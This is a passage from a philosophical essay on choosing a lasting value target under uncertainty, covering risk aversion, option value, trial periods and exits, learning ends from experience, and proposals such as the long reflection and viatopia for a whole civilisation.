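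Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of risk aversion is rational. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue in *Risk writ large* that Buchak supports her theory with examples of small, isolated gambles, although the theory applies to a person's prospects as a whole. They find that when one of her main examples is described at that scale in one natural way, the theory recommends seeking risk instead of avoiding it. Their objection matters here because few choices are as all-encompassing as choosing a permanent target. But a familiar argument for maximising expected value is that gains and losses even out over many gambles, and someone who makes a single permanent choice can't rely on that.

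It may also matter who bears the risk. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, thinks people are allowed to be risk-averse about their own lives but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. If a founder rejects a target with a higher expected value because *she* dislikes risk, everyone she chooses for can expect to be worse off. This is a reason to accept the risk for them, even though gambling with other people's lives at first seems worse than gambling with one's own. The argument is weaker if those people dislike risk as much as she does, because maximising expected welfare would then replace their attitude with one that nobody affected holds.

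### Dividing resources between targets

An agent who can't decide between bliss and variety might devote some of her resources to each. Suppose she controls the resources of a whole society, and that value is *linear*, so that half the resources produce half the value. If she gives a share *s* to bliss and the rest to variety, the expected choiceworthiness is 400*s* + 540(1 − *s*), or 540 − 140*s*. This is highest when *s* is zero, so she should give everything to variety. In general, if value is linear, no mixture can have a higher expected value than the best single target, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to divide resources.

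Dividing the resources does help if each target has diminishing returns. Suppose the value of a target is proportional to the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the resources produces half the value. The total is then 400√*s* + 540√(1 − *s*), which peaks at 672 when bliss gets about 35% of the resources, compared with 540 for variety alone.

A mixture can also be good if the two targets compete for little. In *Moral Uncertainty*, Rebecca is equally unsure whether a life is good because of pleasure or because of self-realisation. She can live for pleasure, study in seclusion, or take a middle path that gives up a little of each. Suppose each extreme life scores 100 on one theory and 0 on the other, and the middle path scores 99 on both. The middle path then has an expected choiceworthiness of 99, against 50 for each extreme, though it isn't the best life on either theory. This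 is a good argument for the middle path if such a path exists, but pleasure and study usually compete for the same hours. If the value of each pursuit is proportional to the hours she spends on it, an even split would score only 50 on both theories, which is no better in expectation than either extreme.

Risk aversion is a separate reason to divide. Suppose two communities each have an independent 30% chance of proving empty. A successful community is worth 1,000 if everyone is in it and 500 if half of them are, and an empty one is worth 0. Putting everyone in one community and putting half in each both have an expected value of 700. But if we square the probability of reaching each level of value, the single community scores 490 and the divided plan about 534, because dividing lowers the chance of getting nothing from 30% to 9%. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*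 similarly concludes that risk-averse donors may have good reason to support several organisations instead of the most promising one.

The article also gives *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of choices whose probabilities are unclear, as a reason to divide. An agent might know only that a target's chance of emptiness is between 0.2 and 0.7. If success is worth 1,000 and emptiness −1,000, the target's expected value is anywhere from 600 down to −400. The middle of that range equals the safe 100, so if she gives even slightly more weight to the bottom of the range than to the top, she should refuse the target. A mixture of two targets could narrow the range if whatever made one worse made the other better. For example, a community with constant challenges and a community with none are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

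Two similar communities might well fail together. If human interests run out after a thousand years, both will go stale, and dividing people between them hardly reduces the risk. Even when the risks are independent, dividing a population makes it less likely that *everyone* ends up in an empty community but more likely that *someone* does. In the example, the chance that at least one community proves empty rises from 30% to 51%. Each resident still faces a 30% chance, so if only individual welfare matters, the residents have no reason to prefer either plan.

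## When is it better to keep the target revisable?

Dividing a society between two communities helps all the residents if they can move. When each community has an independent 30% chance of proving empty, someone who can switch is stuck in an empty one only if both fail, which has a 9% chance of happening. The rules for a one-time decision don't account for this benefit because they assume that nobody can revise the choice, but many choices of a value target are less final.

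Elina Makropulos could revise her aim of living longer. Her dose of the elixir lasted 300 years, and then she had to decide whether to take another. She refused, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boredom* describes as "not suicide exactly, but the choice of death over life". Williams used her story to argue against living for ever, but she could choose not to extend her life. Even if boredom set in early, she had to wait at most 300 years for it to end.

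If the elixir is renewable, drinking it can also be the cautious choice for someone who doesn't know whether a longer life would bore her. It keeps more choices open, since she can still choose to die later but can't choose anything once she has refused it and died. Gorman's advice to be very cautious fits an elixir that never wears off much better than it fits Elina's.

### What a later choice is worth

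*Option value* is the extra value of a choice that leaves later choices open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a classic account of it in a 1974 paper on developing wild land. A planner who leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but if she dams it now, she can't get the valley back. Suppose she will soon know more about the valley's worth. If she only compares damming it today with never damming it, she will undervalue waiting, because she ignores the chance to act on what she learns. This is true even if she doesn't mind risk.

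The *value of information* is the amount by which learning something before choosing raises the expected value of a person's best plan. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers it. If *V*(*a*) is the value of option *a*, then

max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*V*(*a*)] ≤ E[max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*V*(*a*) | result]]

The left side is the best she can do by choosing now. On the right, she sees a result first and then picks the best option given that result. She could always ignore the result and make the same choice as before, so on average she can't do worse. The proof assumes that the information costs nothing, that she will reason correctly about it, and that getting it won't change what she values.

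Suppose an ideal is equally likely to be worth 1,000 or −1,000, and an agent can take a safe 100 instead. The ideal's expected value is 0, so without more information she should take the 100. Now suppose she can first try the ideal without losing anything, and the trial always reveals whether it is empty. Half the time she gets 1,000, and half the time she takes the 100. Her expected value rises from 100 to 550, so the trial is worth 450 to her.

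But emptiness may appear late. Suppose the trial catches only a fifth of the empty cases. She then has a 50% chance of getting 1,000, a 40% chance of staying and getting −1,000, and a 10% chance of finding out in time and taking the 100. Her expected value is 500 − 400 + 10 = 110, so the trial is worth only 10 more than the safe option. In general, if the trial catches a share *c* of the empty cases and she stays whenever it finds nothing wrong, her expected value is 550*c*. When *c* is below about 18%, this is less than 100, and she should take the safe option even if the trial finds nothing wrong.

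If a life that will prove empty is equally likely to start feeling empty in any of its first thousand years, a ten-year trial would catch 1% of cases and a 200-year trial would catch 20%. If the outcome is endless, there may be no year by which emptiness must have appeared, so she learns hardly anything from a short trial unless she has reason to think emptiness comes early.

An exit that stays open helps even if the agent doesn't spot the problem early. Suppose she skips the trial but can leave whenever the life goes flat, and the flat years before she leaves reduce her total value by 200. In the bad case she ends up with 100 − 200 = −100, so her expected value is 450. The exit would still be better than the weak trial if those years reduced her total by up to 880.

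| What the agent has | Expected value |
|---|---|
| One final choice | 100 |
| A trial that catches a fifth of empty cases | 110 |
| A trial that catches half | 275 |
| A trial that catches all of them | 550 |
| A lasting exit that she always uses | 450 |
| A lasting exit that she uses half the time she should | 225 |

The exit has to stay open for as long as the outcome lasts, which is hard to ensure. If each year brings a 1% chance that it closes permanently, it has about a 37% chance of still being open after a century, and about one chance in 23,000 after a thousand years. People who leave also need somewhere to go. A woman who leaves a utopia after four centuries can't have the safe life she turned down, because everyone she would have shared it with is dead.

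### How experience can correct an end

In the invented example, the agent already knows what counts as success. People are often unsure about that too, and may find out only by living with an aim for a while. The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks we learn from experience what is worth pursuing, by something very like the induction we use to learn facts. In his example, Michelle nurses a tree back to life and discovers that she enjoys it, and that she enjoys it because it is a challenge. This gives her some reason to expect to enjoy other challenges.

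In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Elijah Millgram on the Philosophical Life (Ep. 125)*, Millgram complains that people attend to experience when they want to know the facts but discount it when deciding what to do, assuming they already know what they want and only need to work out how to get it.

Michelle's second discovery suggests how someone could learn more from a short trial. A visitor who has had a lovely month in a utopia knows little about its four-hundredth year. But if she can tell that she enjoyed it because everything was new, she should expect the enjoyment to fade. If she enjoyed it because of the friends she made, the enjoyment has a better chance of lasting. She could check by going back for a second month, when the place is familiar, though this wouldn't tell her whether friendship goes stale after three centuries.

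Boredom is the experience most likely to count against an end. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that we need *final ends*, things we value for their own sake, because life without them would be boring. According to Knowt's *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, Millgram replies that ends can become boring too, and that the ability to reset them may be what keeps us engaged. On this view, the boredom Williams feared is often a reason to change one's aims, and is a reason to stop living only if no other aim would do. Elpidorou (2017), in *The good of boredom*, similarly argues that passing boredom helps people grow and build or rebuild a meaningful life.

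Boredom has many causes, and a worthless aim is only one of them. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) proposes that boredom signals that our minds are no longer well engaged. That can happen because a task seems meaningless, but also because we are struggling to pay attention to it. On this account, Schopenhauer looks hasty in taking boredom as proof that existence itself is worthless, a view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him. A writer in Philosophy Now describes being bored on holiday and notes that even deeply meaningful things can bore us.

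A bored resident of a utopia shouldn't conclude straight away that its ideal is empty. She could first try sleeping more, taking on something harder, or spending time with different people. If she is still bored after trying all of these, she has better evidence against the ideal. She can only check this way if she is able to feel bored, so a community that drugs its members against boredom removes one of the main things that would prompt them to leave.

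In *Aspiration* (2018), the American philosopher Agnes Callard describes a slower way of changing one's ends. A student takes a music class because she wants to love classical music, though symphonies still send her to sleep. She acts on a sense that the music has a value she doesn't yet fully grasp, and by listening and practising, she gradually comes to value it as she had hoped. Callard thinks people often acquire new values this way, over years, and that we miss this if we look only at a single moment of choice such as the vampire's bite.

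This removes part of L. A. Paul's problem, because the student never has to choose between two complete lives that she can't compare. Each week she decides whether to come back, knowing slightly more than before. This doesn't help when someone must accept an outcome all at once.

Callard's student and Millgram's Michelle would also treat the same boredom differently. If the student is bored by her third symphony, she may be learning that this music isn't for her, or she may be at an early stage. An aspirant who blames every dull evening on her own ignorance will never find out that she has chosen badly, like Gorman's operagoer who keeps trying to share her grandmother's passion. One sensible test is whether the student hears more in each piece than she did before. If she has heard nothing new for a year, she should probably stop.

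Slow learning also makes short trials misleading in the other direction, because people may give up on an ideal that would have rewarded them later. Suppose a trial identifies every empty ideal but also leads the agent to reject a third of the good ones. Her expected value falls from 550 to 400.

### When trials and exits don't work

A trial may change the person who has to judge it. A month of perfect bliss might leave a visitor unable to want anything else. Good's theorem would then no longer apply, because it assumes that her values stay the same. Someone who wants to remain sober can rationally turn down a free sample of a very addictive drug, even though she would learn something from it. Instead of refusing the trial, the visitor could write down beforehand what would count as failure and ask a friend outside to hold her to the list. But she might then reject something good that she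 had just learned to appreciate.

Contentment is harder to deal with. An exit protects people who notice that something is wrong. Peer, happily carving table legs, notices nothing, so neither a longer trial nor an easier exit would get him out. Before entering, the agent can decide to check the friendships and achievements in the new life as well as her mood, but a convinced hedonist would see no reason to.

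Even people who notice that their life is flat may not leave it. Leaving means giving up friends and habits now for a later benefit, and staying one more week always seems a small loss, though a thousand such weeks add up to almost twenty years. In the invented example, if she leaves in only a share *q* of the cases where she should, the exit gives her an expected value of 450*q*, which is better than the safe 100 only if *q* is above about 22%.

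Unlike most utopias, Elina's elixir has the advantage of running out, so she had to act only if she wanted to go on living. A community could copy this by ending everyone's membership after ten years unless they ask to renew it. The risk is that someone who is happy there forgets to renew, which in Elina's case would mean death.

Keeping an exit open can itself make a life worse. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) let photography students choose one of their own prints to keep. Students who could still swap it afterwards liked their print less than those whose choice was final, and people didn't foresee this. Being able to leave a marriage or a utopia may have a quite different effect, but some goods do seem to depend on staying. Two people who are both always ready to leave are unlikely to build much together. If the chance to leave reduced the value of a good outcome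 in the example by a quarter, the lasting exit would be worth 325 rather than 450, still much better than a final choice.

Waiting can also do more harm than good. The trial that catches a fifth of the empty cases is worth at most 10 to the agent, and a year of an ill person's life could easily be worth more than that. She might also never stop waiting. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal with a bottle of wine that gets better every year. Whenever he thinks of opening it, he would do better to wait, so he never drinks it. Someone who puts off choosing an ideal because another year of thought would improve the choice could end up never choosing one.

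### Reflection for a whole civilisation

A civilisation choosing a target has all these difficulties, and it may be unable to go back. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that it could easily choose badly without noticing. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well. They describe a *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, there is no war, and nature has recovered.

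Even this might fall far short. The residents might live in undifferentiated bliss when a good life also needs friendship and knowledge, or live rich, varied lives when only pleasure counts, wasting resources that could have produced far more of it. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or be too alike. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as a product of many factors, so that a single bad one greatly lowers the total. If ten factors each reach 90% of their best level, the future achieves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its best possible value, which isn't mostly great.

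Their conclusion depends on a demanding standard. They measure value by gambles, so if a future is worth less than half as much as the best one, we should prefer a coin toss between the best future and extinction. They accept that their view would have us prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful. Some readers will reject the view rather than accept this. A world with 35% of the possible value also isn't *empty*. But their argument does support the worry that a future could actually be empty without its residents noticing, since they describe several flaws that contented residents would have no reason to complain about.

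MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, in which people would first make the world safe from catastrophe, and then debate what a good life and a good society are before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill has pictured ten billion people working on these questions for 10,000 years before anyone settles the stars. If humanity could last a billion years, that would use up 0.001% of the time available, so by Arrow and Fisher's reasoning humanity would seem to lose very little by waiting. The people alive during the reflection would lose much more if they had to give up something they wanted now.

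*Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill's essay for Forethought about what to aim for after superintelligent machines arrive, treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. A *viatopia* is a temporary state from which a society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

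MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims for a chosen final state, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks past utopias have a bad record, and that the one-at-a-time approach gives no guidance when many problems arrive at once. His provisional list of interim aims includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. He also wants to keep a wide variety of futures possible.

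Not everyone would see this as a better position. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some religious and conservative views hold that technological progress destroys virtuous ways of living, so abundance would take their followers further from where they want to be. MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, which is a kind of permanent commitment, though probably an unavoidable one. A society that could vote to abolish all future votes would not stay revisable for long, so it has to rule out at least that decision.

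It is much less certain that a long reflection would find the right answer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay to *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that people would probably not converge on one view. They agree today on goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. As a society gets better at producing exactly what it wants, a life designed for pleasure would look less and less like one designed to satisfy desires. People today also agree partly because they have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

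The essay compares moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. In a purely random walk, the typical gap grows with the square root of the number of steps, so reflecting for a hundred times as long would leave people about ten times further apart. This comparison assumes nothing pulls the walkers in the same direction. If good arguments do, a longer walk could bring them together, and the comparison alone doesn't show which is more likely.

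Forethought's further argument is meant to work whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, the correct view may seem so alien that people who learn it won't want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up with the same detailed view. The second half of the argument is more convincing because it builds on the problem Carlsmith found with idealised selves, while the first half's claim that the truth would be alien is largely a guess. The argument also concerns agreement on a near-best future, which requires people to agree about almost everything. They would need much less agreement just to rule out targets that nearly all of them find worthless.

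Complaints have driven much past moral progress, and Forethought points out that some mistakes produce none. Chickens can't organise to protest their treatment, and a future society could design minds that enjoy their servitude and never object to it. So a civilisation can't assume that it will correct an empty ideal just because it allows dissent.

Forethought puts more hope in compromise. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they want, because the majority is satisfied with one galaxy. But a hedonist and a list theorist who each wanted to fill as much space as possible with their own kind of life would have to split it, and each might regard the other's half as wasted.

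A civilisation might also lose its chance to reflect. The people in power might make the most important decisions early and irreversibly, so that nobody could act on what was learned later. Competition between groups could settle the outcome without anyone choosing it, or an idea could spread because it is catchy and then discourage all further questions. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* moved him closer to 10%, and further analysis brought him down to between 5% and 10%. These figures are one person's judgement, and the size of the changes suggests how uncertain they are.

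The pause could make people worse at thinking. Societies that misunderstood the world have suffered for it in war and trade, and without that pressure, beliefs might spread because they are fun to hold or make their holders look good. This is a serious worry about factual beliefs, but it is less clear that anyone ever learned from war what makes a life good. A society could also let science and trade continue while postponing only the steps it can't undo. Free migration would provide another check, because people tend to leave places that don't suit them. But migration is imperfect evidence, since a society may be pleasant to live in only because it lives off its neighbours.

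People's values might also change for lack of anything urgent to care about. Many reformers, like the young Mill, build their lives around a problem that needs solving, but in a long reflection people would already have dealt with the worst problems. Those deciding what to aim for would live in something like a permanent Chautauqua. They might undervalue struggle because they had never needed it, or overvalue it because they missed it. But after centuries there, they would know far more about whether such a life becomes dull than James did after a week.
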